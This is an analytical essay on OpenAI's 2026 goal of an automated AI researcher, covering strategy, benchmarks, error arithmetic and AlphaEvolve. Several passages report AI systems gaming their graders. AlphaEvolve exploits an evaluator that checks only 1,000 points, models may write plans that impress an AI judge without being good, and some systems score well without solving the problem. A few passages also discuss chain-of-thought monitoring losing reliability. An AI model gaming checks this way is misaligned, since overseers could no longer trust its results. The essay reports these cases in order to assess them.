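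Suppose a third agent, whose job is to look for mistakes, then reads a sample of the removed documents and finds that most of them were advertisements and cookie notices. Perhaps the models improved because the filter removed bad text, and repetition had little to do with it. A careless system would have skipped this check and reported that repetition harms training. To test the new explanation, the lead agent adds as much repeated text to the filtered data as the filter had removed, but uses well-written articles. If repetition was the problem, the loss should go back up to about 3.02. The new models average 2.98, only slightly worse than before, so bad text seems to have caused most of the difference. The agent's next hypothesis is about filtering for quality.

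Present methods cover most of this example fairly well. Tests check the filter, the training runs produce a number, and notes saved in files let the work continue from one day to the next. But the decisive step was when an agent questioned a result that had passed every check. No automatic grader would have marked the careless report as wrong, because its figures were correct and only its explanation was mistaken.

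### Results in mathematics and science

New discoveries are stronger evidence for OpenAI's argument than any amount of routine coding, because a model can't have copied them from its training data. In March 2026, such evidence was still fairly modest. Researchers had used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, to find new solutions to some unsolved mathematical problems and to make progress on a handful of questions in biology, chemistry and physics. People chose the questions and judged which of the model's suggestions were good. These results showed that a model could contribute ideas to research, which is still far short of running a laboratory on its own.

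The evidence was much stronger by the autumn. Pachocki wrote in his November essay, according to overfeed.news, that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared the same month. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, wrote that the proof and a report on AI speeding up AI research had alarmed many people in the AI industry.

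These results make it hard to maintain that language models can only rearrange what people already know, or that they cannot sustain a long, original argument. Proofs this difficult need many steps that depend on one another, and a single false step can invalidate everything after it. The results also support the idea that general improvements carry over to particular fields, since OpenAI had chosen not to prioritize mathematical research. Pachocki's link between pretraining and mathematical discovery is harder to assess. OpenAI was improving its reasoning training in the same period, so a lower loss may not account for all of the progress.

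Mathematics is also the most favourable case for these methods. The Riemann hypothesis was a precise statement, and mathematicians had agreed for more than a century that it was worth proving. Others can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. A system could be excellent at such problems and still have poor research judgement, because other people have already chosen the problem and defined success.

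### Where the argument is weakest

The methods described so far all depend to some extent on checkable answers. Reinforcement learning needs a score, coding agents rely on tests, and 50 attempts are better than one only if something can pick out the successful attempt. Open-ended research has far fewer checkable answers. Nobody can grade the choice of a research direction until long afterwards, and even then a good idea may have failed because it was badly executed.

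Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded much of this in a September essay, where he wrote that training favours abilities that are easy to measure. He added that OpenAI spends a lot of time trying to understand how abilities carry over from one kind of task to another, and that its large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. Based on internal results, he still has "a strong expectation" that AI progress could continue at this speed into recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has not published enough of those results for others to judge whether they justify his confidence.

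One reply to this difficulty is that another AI can do the grading. Developers already use this method to teach models good behaviour, with one model judging whether another's actions agree with a written set of principles. An AI could similarly score a research plan for originality, feasibility and the quality of its controls. But Pachocki himself calls the method brittle for alignment, because it depends heavily on which situations the training covers. A model might also learn to write research plans that impress the grader without being good.

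A better reply is that AI research is easier to check than research in most other sciences. If an agent proposes a new training method, it can train two small models and compare their losses, as in the example of the duplicate documents, and it may have the answer the same day. OpenAI could therefore train a system on thousands of small research projects and reward it for those that produced a better model. This might teach the system a good deal about choosing experiments, although improvements in small models sometimes disappear in large ones, and testing them at full size is far too expensive to do thousands of times.

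OpenAI might also hope that judgement comes from pretraining without any special rewards. The papers, code and discussions that a model learns to predict contain many examples of scientists choosing between ideas and explaining why. Pachocki notes that models with better pretraining are becoming much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. Judgement may develop this way, but there is little direct evidence of it yet. According to Kahn, high-level planning was still a minimal share of the work that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents in September. Perhaps the agents weren't good enough at it, or the researchers preferred to do it themselves.

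These replies are much more convincing for research that makes AI more capable than for research that makes it safer. A more capable model has a lower loss or solves more problems, and a program can measure both. There is no comparable measure of whether a model will hold to human values in situations unlike those in its training. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to work on both deep learning and alignment, but if training continues to favour what is easy to measure, the system will probably become good at deep learning first.

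## Why OpenAI is concentrating its research on this goal

OpenAI says it is organising its research around an automated researcher mainly because it believes that it would otherwise fall behind other laboratories and that its staff cannot make enough progress on alignment without help from AI.

### Staying at the frontier

In his September essay, Pachocki calls a focus on recursive self-improvement "the only way to remain at the frontier" of AI research, and compares it with the choice OpenAI made around 2017. He recalled on the spring podcast, as transcribed by The Transcript Desk, that when he joined early that year, OpenAI was like an academic laboratory, pursuing many ideas without much thought for scaling them up. This changed because OpenAI succeeded in scaling up robotics, language models, and programs that learned by playing against themselves. It set out to get far more computing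 power than it had planned, and moved its research towards the few directions that could use it.

That bet succeeded, but it is only a partial precedent, because OpenAI was right about computing power without knowing which line of work would benefit most. Pachocki singles out the language networks only "in retrospect", and he told the podcast that he had expected video generation to take off before text. The experience is a good reason to concentrate on methods that scale, but also a reason to keep working on more than one of them.

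Another attraction of the new bet is that a lead in automated research might grow by itself. The Information reported from a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026 that many researchers believe rivals would struggle to catch up with the first laboratory to reach recursive self-improvement. If two laboratories each need a year to produce a new generation of models, and one acquires an AI system that cuts this to eight months, then after two years it will have produced three generations and its rival two. The gap widens if each generation also shortens the next cycle. This assumes that faster research shortens the whole cycle, which is disputed.

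Pachocki thinks a mild version of this has already begun. He said on the podcast that research managers normally try not to worry too much about the quality of the current model and focus on the long term. But the current model now does so much of the work that its quality helps determine how fast OpenAI's research moves. It can therefore make sense to postpone other work to improve the model first. If a project would take 12 months with today's tools, a lab that first spends six months improving its model will finish sooner only if the better model more than doubles the speed of the work.

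Pachocki stresses in the essay that the research community as a whole probably should not greatly accelerate deep learning research, especially in the short term. This is consistent with OpenAI pursuing the goal itself, since a company can think a race is unwise and still prefer not to lose it. But OpenAI's effort also gives its rivals a reason to speed up.

### Help with alignment and defence

Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that alignment is itself a hard research problem, and that OpenAI's researchers will need AI systems to test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives. OpenAI said in September that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. The two jobs require much the same skills, since both involve forming a hypothesis about a model, running an experiment and interpreting the outcome.

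Pachocki also argues that the alignment advances he considers most concrete were closely tied to advances in AI generally. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further and was key to making the early AI assistants. The other was chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions and became possible only with reasoning models. He doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models behave in unfamiliar situations, at least without more powerful AI to help.

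His second example, chain-of-thought monitoring, weakens the argument somewhat. General progress produced this method, but according to the same essay, OpenAI can rely on it less and less as models advance, partly because newer ones do more without writing out their reasoning. Pachocki admits that progress in alignment may not outpace progress in intelligence by enough, so an automated researcher would have to become very good at alignment work early.

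He finds defence against other people's AI the most persuasive reason to train much smarter models quickly, more so than alignment. This defence includes securing computer systems, stopping rogue agents as they act, and inventing new protective measures. OpenAI also endorses these benefits in its September report, but adds that they do not mean the company should necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement.

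### What concentration means for researchers

OpenAI put AI research ahead of mathematics even though it had spent years testing its models on mathematics and Pachocki told Heaven in March that an automated mathematician would be relatively easy to build. On the spring podcast, he explained that mathematics had been the "North Star" for reasoning models because progress in it was so easy to measure. He said it became less useful as a guide once the models could handle research-level problems, and he wanted the next models to be useful in the real world, above all in research.

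He still sees a "definite transfer" from mathematical reasoning to AI research and notes that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians, so the company has not given up on mathematics.

OpenAI has also used the goal to bring together work on reasoning, agents and interpretability, which a laboratory could run as separate programmes. An automated researcher that works for days needs reasoning to decide what to try next and an agent's tools to run experiments. Interpretability is supposed to show whether the system is doing what its users intended. Pachocki hopes, for example, to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a model's internal activity.

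OpenAI is merging its software in the same way. Its president, Greg Brockman, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in April that the company had built several slightly different versions of the software that connects a model to tools and information, and was replacing them with one. In the interview, titled *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he defended choosing a single direction by saying that "the sum of random vectors is zero", meaning that efforts in different directions cancel out.

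OpenAI is also shifting its spending toward agents. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in Seoul that researchers would soon spend as much on Codex as OpenAI spends on hiring researchers, according to The Information. A manager with the budget for another researcher could instead give the existing ones more agents. Chen's comparison is imprecise because he gave no amounts, and "hiring" could mean salaries or only recruitment costs. OpenAI also runs Codex itself, so much of what it gives up is chip time it could have used for other work, such as running experiments or serving paying customers.

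### What OpenAI cut or moved in 2026

The best-documented sacrifice is Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The company announced on 24 March that it would close the app, which also ended a $1 billion deal with Disney. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* reports that Altman soon explained the decision by saying OpenAI had to concentrate its computing power and product capacity on the next generation of "automated researchers and companies". He compared this with the time of GPT-3, when OpenAI stopped robotics and other projects that were going well. Business Today's *“I felt terrible…,” said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026) reports that he decided against building Sora into ChatGPT partly because he thought it might encourage addictive use.

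Reporters mostly gave commercial explanations. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) pointed to how much computing power Sora used and to competition from Anthropic and Google. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) added that the app was unprofitable and a legal risk for a company that might soon go public. It also quotes Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, telling staff that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business users.

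These explanations are compatible, since the chips that Sora used could serve both OpenAI's researchers and its business customers. But Altman's is more flattering, and Simo's instruction to staff was about customers. OpenAI also stopped handling purchases in its shopping service that week. Axios treated this as part of the same commercial retreat, and no evidence links it to the automated researcher.

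Other research at OpenAI had begun to run short of resources earlier. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times in February, draws on accounts from ten current and former employees. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to senior executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that those working on anything other than language models often got none, or too few to test whether an idea worked. The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected, and OpenAI had wound down other projects over the previous year. The article attributes all this to the competition facing ChatGPT, which led Altman to declare a "code red" in December after Google released a stronger model.

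The same report connects three departures with the change of strategy, but only Jerry Tworek's was about how to build more capable AI. Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left after a dispute with Pachocki about which research to fund. Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic after OpenAI gave her what two people called an "impossible" job, protecting the mental health of users who had become attached to ChatGPT. The economist Tom Cunningham suggested that OpenAI was giving up impartial research for work that promoted the company.

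Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science initiative, and Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, left the company in April. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported both departures in the context of a reorganisation of OpenAI's products. Weil's departure is more striking because accelerating science is one of OpenAI's stated aims, but there is no public evidence that he left because of the automated researcher.

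One appointment is explicitly linked to the goal. Lilian Weng returned to OpenAI in July to work on recursive self-improvement, days after stepping down from the AI company Thinking Machines (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*).

OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team in November. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) attributes this to new thinking about the best way to build general-purpose robots, now that OpenAI's general models can start to control them. The researchers moved to divisions under Chen and Brockman, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026). Neither source's explanation mentions the automated researcher. In April, Brockman had said that the research behind Sora would continue as part of robotics, so OpenAI has presumably had to move that work for the second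 time in a year.

OpenAI kept its image generator, however. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI could keep investing in it because it uses the same GPT technology as the company's text models, whereas Sora belonged to "a different branch of the tech tree". Generating images contributes very little to AI research, so the goal of building an automated researcher can't explain this choice, but the image generator does share its underlying technology with Codex. The changes of 2026 make more sense as a concentration on one family of models, with automated research as its most ambitious use.

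### One research goal and three company goals

In the June plan, the automated AI researcher is only one of OpenAI's three main goals. The other two are to accelerate the economy, with the gains widely shared, and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Altman and Pachocki write that OpenAI began with a research phase, then became a product company, and is now entering a third phase. They write that "the bigger task" is now to turn the models' abilities into tools people can use.

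This is hard to reconcile with a company that has staked everything on automating research. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reads the passage about tools as a tacit admission that customers may not adopt AI fast enough to produce the revenue OpenAI needs. The company needs a great deal of revenue, and investors who have put in so much money expect products. TheWrap reported a new investment of $110 billion, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, and a possible stock market listing as early as the last quarter of 2026.

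The three goals partly support each other. A model that can plan an experiment and detect its own mistakes is also better at preparing accounts or arranging a trip, and revenue from those uses pays for more chips. On the spring podcast, Pachocki said that most of OpenAI's research had long focused on future systems and had become increasingly independent of its short-term product strategy. He described the company's new focus on products as finally deploying what the researchers had built.

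But OpenAI's goals compete for computing power. Brockman said the company did not have enough even for its two most important applications, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Chips that are serving ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users can't run experiments at the same time. Altman's original description of the automated researcher as "the core thrust of our research program" is therefore more accurate than saying the whole company has a single purpose. How much priority even the research programme gets depends on how OpenAI divides its chips when they run short, and it has not published those figures.

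### The cost to exploratory research

Tworek, who left OpenAI in January after seven years, thinks this kind of concentration leaves too little room for risky ideas. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarises his argument from a podcast interview. He argues that the large laboratories are all refining the same Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and selling products that most users can't tell apart. They have to keep showing strong results to keep users and justify their spending on chips. He also says that rigid departments make it hard to work across teams, and that salaries are so high that researchers avoid projects that might put their jobs at risk.

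If he is right about the whole industry, the risk is greater than that of one company choosing badly, because no laboratory would have an alternative ready if their shared bet failed.

Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning without losing what it already knew. A language model's training normally ends before anyone uses it. An agent can keep notes and reread them, but unlike a person, the model itself is no more experienced at the end of a project than at the start. Tworek considers continual learning one of the last important capabilities needed for AGI. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI's leaders refused him the staff and computing power he asked for, and Pachocki disagreed with his scientific approach and thought the existing language models were more promising.

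On the spring podcast, Pachocki said the excitement about continual learning left him "a little confused". He agrees that continual learning is the goal, but thinks language models already do it in context, by learning from the instructions, examples and results in their input. On this view, further pretraining and reinforcement learning will make them better at it, so OpenAI is not neglecting the problem.

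The disagreement matters for the automated researcher, which is supposed to work on large projects for long periods. If notes and a large context are enough for such work, OpenAI avoided expensive and unnecessary research, but otherwise it turned down research that its main goal depends on. Tworek has a stake in the question because OpenAI rejected his proposal, but he also helped develop the reasoning models that the plan relies on. He admits that he once expected scaled-up reinforcement learning to lead straight to AGI and that it proved less powerful than he had thought. He still expects AGI by 2029, so he isn't arguing that progress has stalled.

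OpenAI rejects the broader charge. Chen told the Financial Times that long-term, foundational research still accounts for most of the company's computing power and investment, with "hundreds of bottom-up projects" on questions beyond any single product. He also expressed confidence in the roadmap towards an automated researcher. His claims may well be accurate without resolving the complaint, because training a very large language model can count as foundational research, and hundreds of projects can exist while most of them have too little computing power to prove anything. A former senior employee described roughly that situation, saying other research was possible in theory but people doing it felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

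Pachocki's better defence is that a laboratory can also fail by spreading its resources too thin, which is why he reserves computing power for the most scalable methods. This is a serious point, because some ideas show their value only at a scale that no small project can reach. But that doesn't make small projects a waste. Brockman's image of vectors is misleading here, because an exploratory project that fails uses up chips and time but does not cancel out a success elsewhere, and one that succeeds can change the direction of all the others. Brockman replied "absolutely, yes" when Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by relying so heavily on its text models.

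## How the plan was received, and the doubt that it can work

Much of the press coverage in March 2026 drew on a single interview that Pachocki gave to Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review. Even so, readers of different outlets could get quite different ideas of the plan.

Heaven stressed the scale of the commitment. The headline was that OpenAI was "throwing everything into" the project, which was rather strong wording, since the company also had products to sell to hundreds of millions of people. But he also reported the limits that Pachocki saw in current agents and the doubts of an outside researcher, Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI.

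The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* focused mainly on those limits. It also quoted Pachocki as saying that "you still want people in charge and setting the goals". But he also said that data centres could eventually do the work of whole companies like OpenAI or Google with only a handful of people. He called this "extremely concentrated power that's in some ways unprecedented".

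Users of the news app Inshorts got a different impression on 22 March from Agarwal (2026), *OpenAI building fully automated AI researcher that needs no human help*. Below that headline, Agarwal's short summary of a NewsBytes story is more careful. It describes a system that can "independently tackle problems too complex for humans", and an intern for a small number of specific problems. But it leaves out the people who would set the goals, so it doesn't correct the headline. A system can work independently and still need people, just as a building contractor works independently only after a client has decided what to build, and the client can still inspect the work.

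On 29 October 2025, the day after OpenAI first gave its dates, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information had asked the more useful question of how realistic the 2028 timeline was. She noted how specific Pachocki's prediction was and connected it with OpenAI's heavy emphasis on coding, which could help models take over researchers' tasks such as solving mathematical problems and running experiments. Downey doubts whether success at coding will carry over to the rest of science.

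### The study behind Downey's remark

Downey told Heaven that GPT-5 had come out ahead on a set of scientific tasks but had made many errors. The article doesn't name the study, but it was very probably *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), since Downey is a co-author and the results match his remark.

AstaBench contains more than 2,400 problems in 11 parts. In some, an agent has to find scientific papers or answer questions about them. In others, it has to reproduce published experiments, look for patterns in a dataset, or carry out a whole computer-based research project and write a report. The test provides standard tools, including a notebook for running code and a collection of papers with a fixed cut-off date. This makes it easier to tell whether an agent did well because of its reasoning or because it had a better search engine.

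Bragg and colleagues tested 57 agents. GPT-5 scored 44.0% overall when it ran in ReAct, a simple general-purpose design in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Asta v0, a system the Allen Institute (Ai2) built for scientific work, scored highest, at 53.0%. It passed each problem to one of five specialised helpers and didn't use GPT-5, according to Ai2's announcement of the test, *AstaBench* (2025). So GPT-5 led only among general-purpose agents. Ai2 both wrote the test and built the winning agent, which is a reason to be cautious about the nine-point gap but hardly a reason to doubt that the scores were low.

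The agents were much better at some tasks than others. The best scored around 80% or more on questions about the scientific literature, but none exceeded 34% on data analysis. On setting up and running machine learning experiments from published papers, GPT-5 scored 41%, and all but two agents scored below 25%. In the complete research projects, the best agents completed up to about 70% of the individual steps, but the best finished every step in only 1% of projects.

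These figures are out of date, because they come from models that are well over a year old. Even GPT-5 could perhaps have done somewhat better, since Ai2 ran the general-purpose agents at medium reasoning effort. The difference between 70% and 1% will stay relevant for longer, because better models have the same problem on longer projects.

### How small errors accumulate

If an agent completes each step of a project independently with probability p, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. For ten steps at 70%, this is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Bragg and colleagues make this calculation and point out that the best agent did even worse.

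The most serious technical doubt is that an agent can be right nearly all the time and still be unable to finish long research projects by itself. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would finish a twenty-step project only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it would finish about 82% of twenty-step projects but only 37% of hundred-step projects, and OpenAI wants its 2028 system to deliver large projects.

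By the same formula, an agent has an even chance of finishing a project of about 0.69/(1 − p) steps. That is about 14 steps at 95% reliability per step, 69 at 99%, and nearly 700 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a fifth makes the feasible project about five times as long. Someone who looked only at whether agents finish long projects might therefore see almost no progress for years and then a great deal within months.

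Agents can also correct themselves. Suppose an agent gets 95% of its steps right, detects 80% of its errors, and retries each of those steps once. Out of 1,000 steps, 950 succeed on the first try. The agent detects 40 of the 50 errors, and 38 of the 40 retries succeed, which makes 988 successes. In general, if p is the chance that an attempt at a step succeeds and d is the share of errors the agent detects, one retry raises the reliability of a step from p to p + (1 − p) × d × p. At 0.988 per step, all twenty steps in a task succeed about 79% of the time, compared with 36% without correction.

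| Share of errors the agent notices | Reliability of each step after one retry | Chance of completing twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| 40% | 96.9% | 53% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 79% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

In the 80% case, 12 of the 1,000 steps still fail, two because the retry also failed and ten because the agent never noticed the error. Unlimited retries would raise the agent's chance of completing twenty steps only to about 81%, so better checking would help far more than more retries.

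This calculation assumes that every step is necessary and equally hard, that the agent notices an error before building on it, and that it never mistakes good work for bad. It also assumes that errors are independent, which is the most doubtful assumption. An agent that has misunderstood what a metric measures will probably misunderstand it again when it retries, and another agent running the same model may well approve the mistake. Retrying then helps less than the table shows.

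The simple formula can also underestimate success when errors cluster in the same projects. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in three quarters of its projects and gets 80% of the steps right in the rest. It still averages 95% per step, but it finishes about 75% of its twenty-step projects, more than twice as many as the formula predicts.

The share of errors an agent notices probably varies more between fields than anything else in the calculation, since tests reveal mistakes in software far more readily than a simulation reveals them in chemistry. An agent that noticed 80% of its errors in software and 40% in chemistry would complete 79% of its twenty-step projects in software and 53% in chemistry. This is a good reason to share Downey's uncertainty about whether the success of coding agents will carry over to other sciences, even if the models keep improving.

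### A newer score on the same test

The agents have improved since Downey's study. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 81.6% in September on the harder of AstaBench's two sets of complete research projects. That set is only one of AstaBench's 11 parts, so the score can't be compared with the overall scores of 44% and 53%.

Their system, Qiushi Engine, used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to work on 40 projects in AI and language processing. For each one, the agent received a hypothesis and a description of what to compare and measure. It had to write the code, run the experiments and report the results. On average, a project took almost ten hours and cost about $15. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the report, code and output files against a list of requirements and gave no credit for claims that the code did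 not support.

Qiushi Engine met 416 of the 507 requirements (82.1%), but it met every requirement in only four of the 40 projects. That 10% completion rate is still about three times the best rate Li and colleagues cite for Ai2's earlier agents. Projects had 12.7 requirements on average, and 0.821 to the power of 12.7 is about 8%, so the simple formula comes quite close to the actual 10%. The 82.1% already reflects the benefit of self-correction, since the records include 184 repair stages across the 40 projects.

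Li and colleagues found that the main gaps were in repeated runs, external models or data, specified metrics, and ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see how much it contributes. Several of these are omissions, which, unlike a crash, produce no error message to alert the agent. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether a small improvement was luck. But a project that lacks one of 13 requirements can still have value, and a person could often supply the missing run. The completion rate therefore understates how useful Qiushi Engine would be as an assistant, though 10% seems about fair as a measure of whether it could replace the researcher.

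### Why research judgement is hard to train

Agents do not choose the research question in these AstaBench projects, so even a perfect score would not show that they can. A second doubt about OpenAI's plan is that training an agent to choose questions may be much harder than training it to carry out a project.

Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, and a research direction may take a year to produce a single ambiguous result. Suppose good directions succeed 30% of the time and poor ones 20%. Someone would need to see about 290 of each kind, more than any research director sees in a career, to have an 80% chance of telling them apart by the usual statistical standard. A model could learn a little from each result without meeting that standard, but it would be learning mostly from noise.

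The results are also hard to interpret. A research direction may fail because the idea was wrong, because the code had a bug, or because the laboratory gave the chips to another team. Laboratories learn little about the proposals they reject, so the records used to train a model would seldom show that a rejected idea was the better one. People may also disagree about what counted as success. After a year, a small improvement that works looks better than a failed project that showed why a whole approach could never scale, though the failure may turn out to be more useful.

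Quick tests on small models ease this problem in AI research, but they mainly teach an agent to choose the next experiment. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) tests this short-range choice in biology, chemistry and materials science. It turns six published studies into exercises in which an agent can make a limited number of measurements. In one, the agent searches 2,764 conditions for a chemical reaction and may test 48 of them in each of four rounds, using the results of one round to plan the next. To pass, it must find enough good candidates and deliver a model that predicts which untested candidates will do well.

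The best of the ten agents passed in 72% of its trials. On the hardest exercise, all the agents together passed only five of 30 attempts. Some made good predictions but found too few good candidates, while others found enough candidates but predicted poorly. These are respectable results on a task that Wen and Liu estimate would take an expert 8 to 12 hours. But the agents were given a fixed set of options and a stated objective, and researchers seldom have either.

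*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested something closer to everyday scientific judgement. Their company, Gamow Labs, drew 20 decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agents received the records that existed at the time of each decision and had to commit to the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41% of the criteria, which came from the laboratory's actual decisions. Each agent attempted each task only once. The laboratory's decision was also not necessarily the best one, so an agent with a better idea could have lost marks.

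The agents understood the earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints brought out the knowledge they needed. They apparently had trouble telling which of the available facts mattered. This is a weakness in a researcher, but it is more encouraging for OpenAI than a lack of knowledge, because further training might teach a model to use what it already knows.

One startup is already attempting such training. According to SnipVote's *Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni, says its AI ‘teammate’ just outperformed Anthropic* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch report, Inherent used reinforcement learning to give a fairly small model "research taste", and the model did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at replicating published research. Published papers are convenient for this training because their results already exist, but an agent that replicates a paper doesn't have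 to decide whether the question was worth asking.

Agents can struggle with more open-ended work even in machine learning, where feedback is fastest. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported in November that five models missed the target in a test of 25 machine learning research challenges. The models had 12 hours and powerful Nvidia chips, and had to devise their own experiments and measures of success.

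### Which doubts remain

Later results have weakened the argument about high error rates more than the argument about judgement. Terminal-Bench-Science, a test led by researchers at Stanford University, has 70 tasks taken from scientists' own work in fields from biology to engineering. In August 2026, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, completed 30.0% of them, while the same agent software running the older Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10.5%. Given such a large gain between two versions of a model, it is unwise to infer much about models in 2028 from GPT-5's mistakes.

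The autumn's results in mathematics also show that AI can sustain a very long chain of reasoning when others can check every step. They are weaker evidence of what AI can do in subjects where errors can go unnoticed. Downey's question is still open in those subjects, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes may still fail to notice the ones it makes.

Doubt about AI's judgement has weakened for short-term choices in AI research, where the TasteVal experiment found Claude Opus 5.5 more efficient than human experts at choosing experiments. It remains strong for decisions about what to study over months or years, which OpenAI's staff were still making in September.

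How much this matters for the 2028 goal depends on what OpenAI expects the system to do. Fortune (2026) described the automated AI researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. If OpenAI wants such a system, it has to learn how to train long-range judgement, or find that it develops without special training. But if people still choose the questions, as Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that they would, OpenAI could reach the 2028 goal without solving this problem.

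## How other laboratories automate research

Training an AI to choose good research questions is hard, so much of the field leaves the choice to people. Someone picks a problem and writes a program that scores answers, and the AI searches for a better answer, sometimes for days. Such a system is narrower than the one OpenAI plans for 2028, but its builders can publish a score and compare it with earlier human results.

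The builders prefer problems with solutions that can be scored automatically, mainly because language models produce so many bad ideas along with the good ones. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that automatic evaluation lets a system discard a model's incorrect suggestions.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that working on well-specified problems takes people's time away from the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, also think well-specified problems are comparatively safe to automate, because researchers can check ideas with an objective test instead of relying on flawed judgement. That is only partly true, since people write the tests, and several of these systems have found ways to score well without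 solving the problem.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, improves computer programs through a process that resembles evolution. It has worked on the problem of how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions, but nobody knows the answer in 11 dimensions.

The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator program that checks and scores each proposed solution. AlphaEvolve gives a language model several earlier programs with their scores and asks it to change the code. The evaluator runs the new version, and a database stores the result. Later rounds build mostly on programs that scored well, but the database also keeps different kinds of programs so that the search doesn't narrow to one approach too early. For the spheres, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement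 of 593, one more than the previous record.

In most of the mathematical work, AlphaEvolve improved programs that search for a solution instead of writing the solution directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that a single slow call to a language model can then start a search through millions of candidates with little compute.

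Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best published solution on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Its most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) with complex entries using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Saving one multiplication matters because a computer can apply the method repeatedly to much larger matrices.

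Google also used AlphaEvolve to make its own computing more efficient. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres. Another improvement made an important piece of code for training Gemini, Google's main family of models, 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, so an AI system sped up the training of its own successors, though only slightly. The saving in engineers' time was much larger, since optimizing the code took days instead of months.

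According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its next AI chips, and the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, which had previously taken people months. In an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) note that the system became generally available to customers in July 2026.

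Other developers can get results similar to AlphaEvolve's with the same approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

### How much people contribute

Novikov and colleagues write that a human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". Defining the "What?" can take a lot of work. Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and usually needed at most a few hours to set one up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. The difference probably depends on how precisely the problem is defined at the start. Mathematicians already know exactly what counts as a valid arrangement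 of spheres, but an engineer may discover a missing requirement only when AlphaEvolve produces a design that violates it.

Expert advice also improves the search. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for the smallest possible set of points with a certain geometric property, and it found only fairly large ones. When they reran the experiment, adding only that a much smaller set was possible, AlphaEvolve immediately did far better and eventually found sets of about that size. The hint didn't explain how to construct them, but it showed that the search was worth continuing, which a researcher on an open problem often doesn't know. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when an expert in the problem was using it.

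The scoring rule needs similar care. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than the number that touch, which gives no credit for bringing two cylinders closer together. Georgiev and colleagues also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". If a curve has to stay above zero everywhere but the evaluator checks it at only 1,000 points, AlphaEvolve may find a curve that dips below zero between those points. They concluded that AlphaEvolve was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights, although other kinds of AI systems have since solved some of those problems.

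### Replacing tests with proofs

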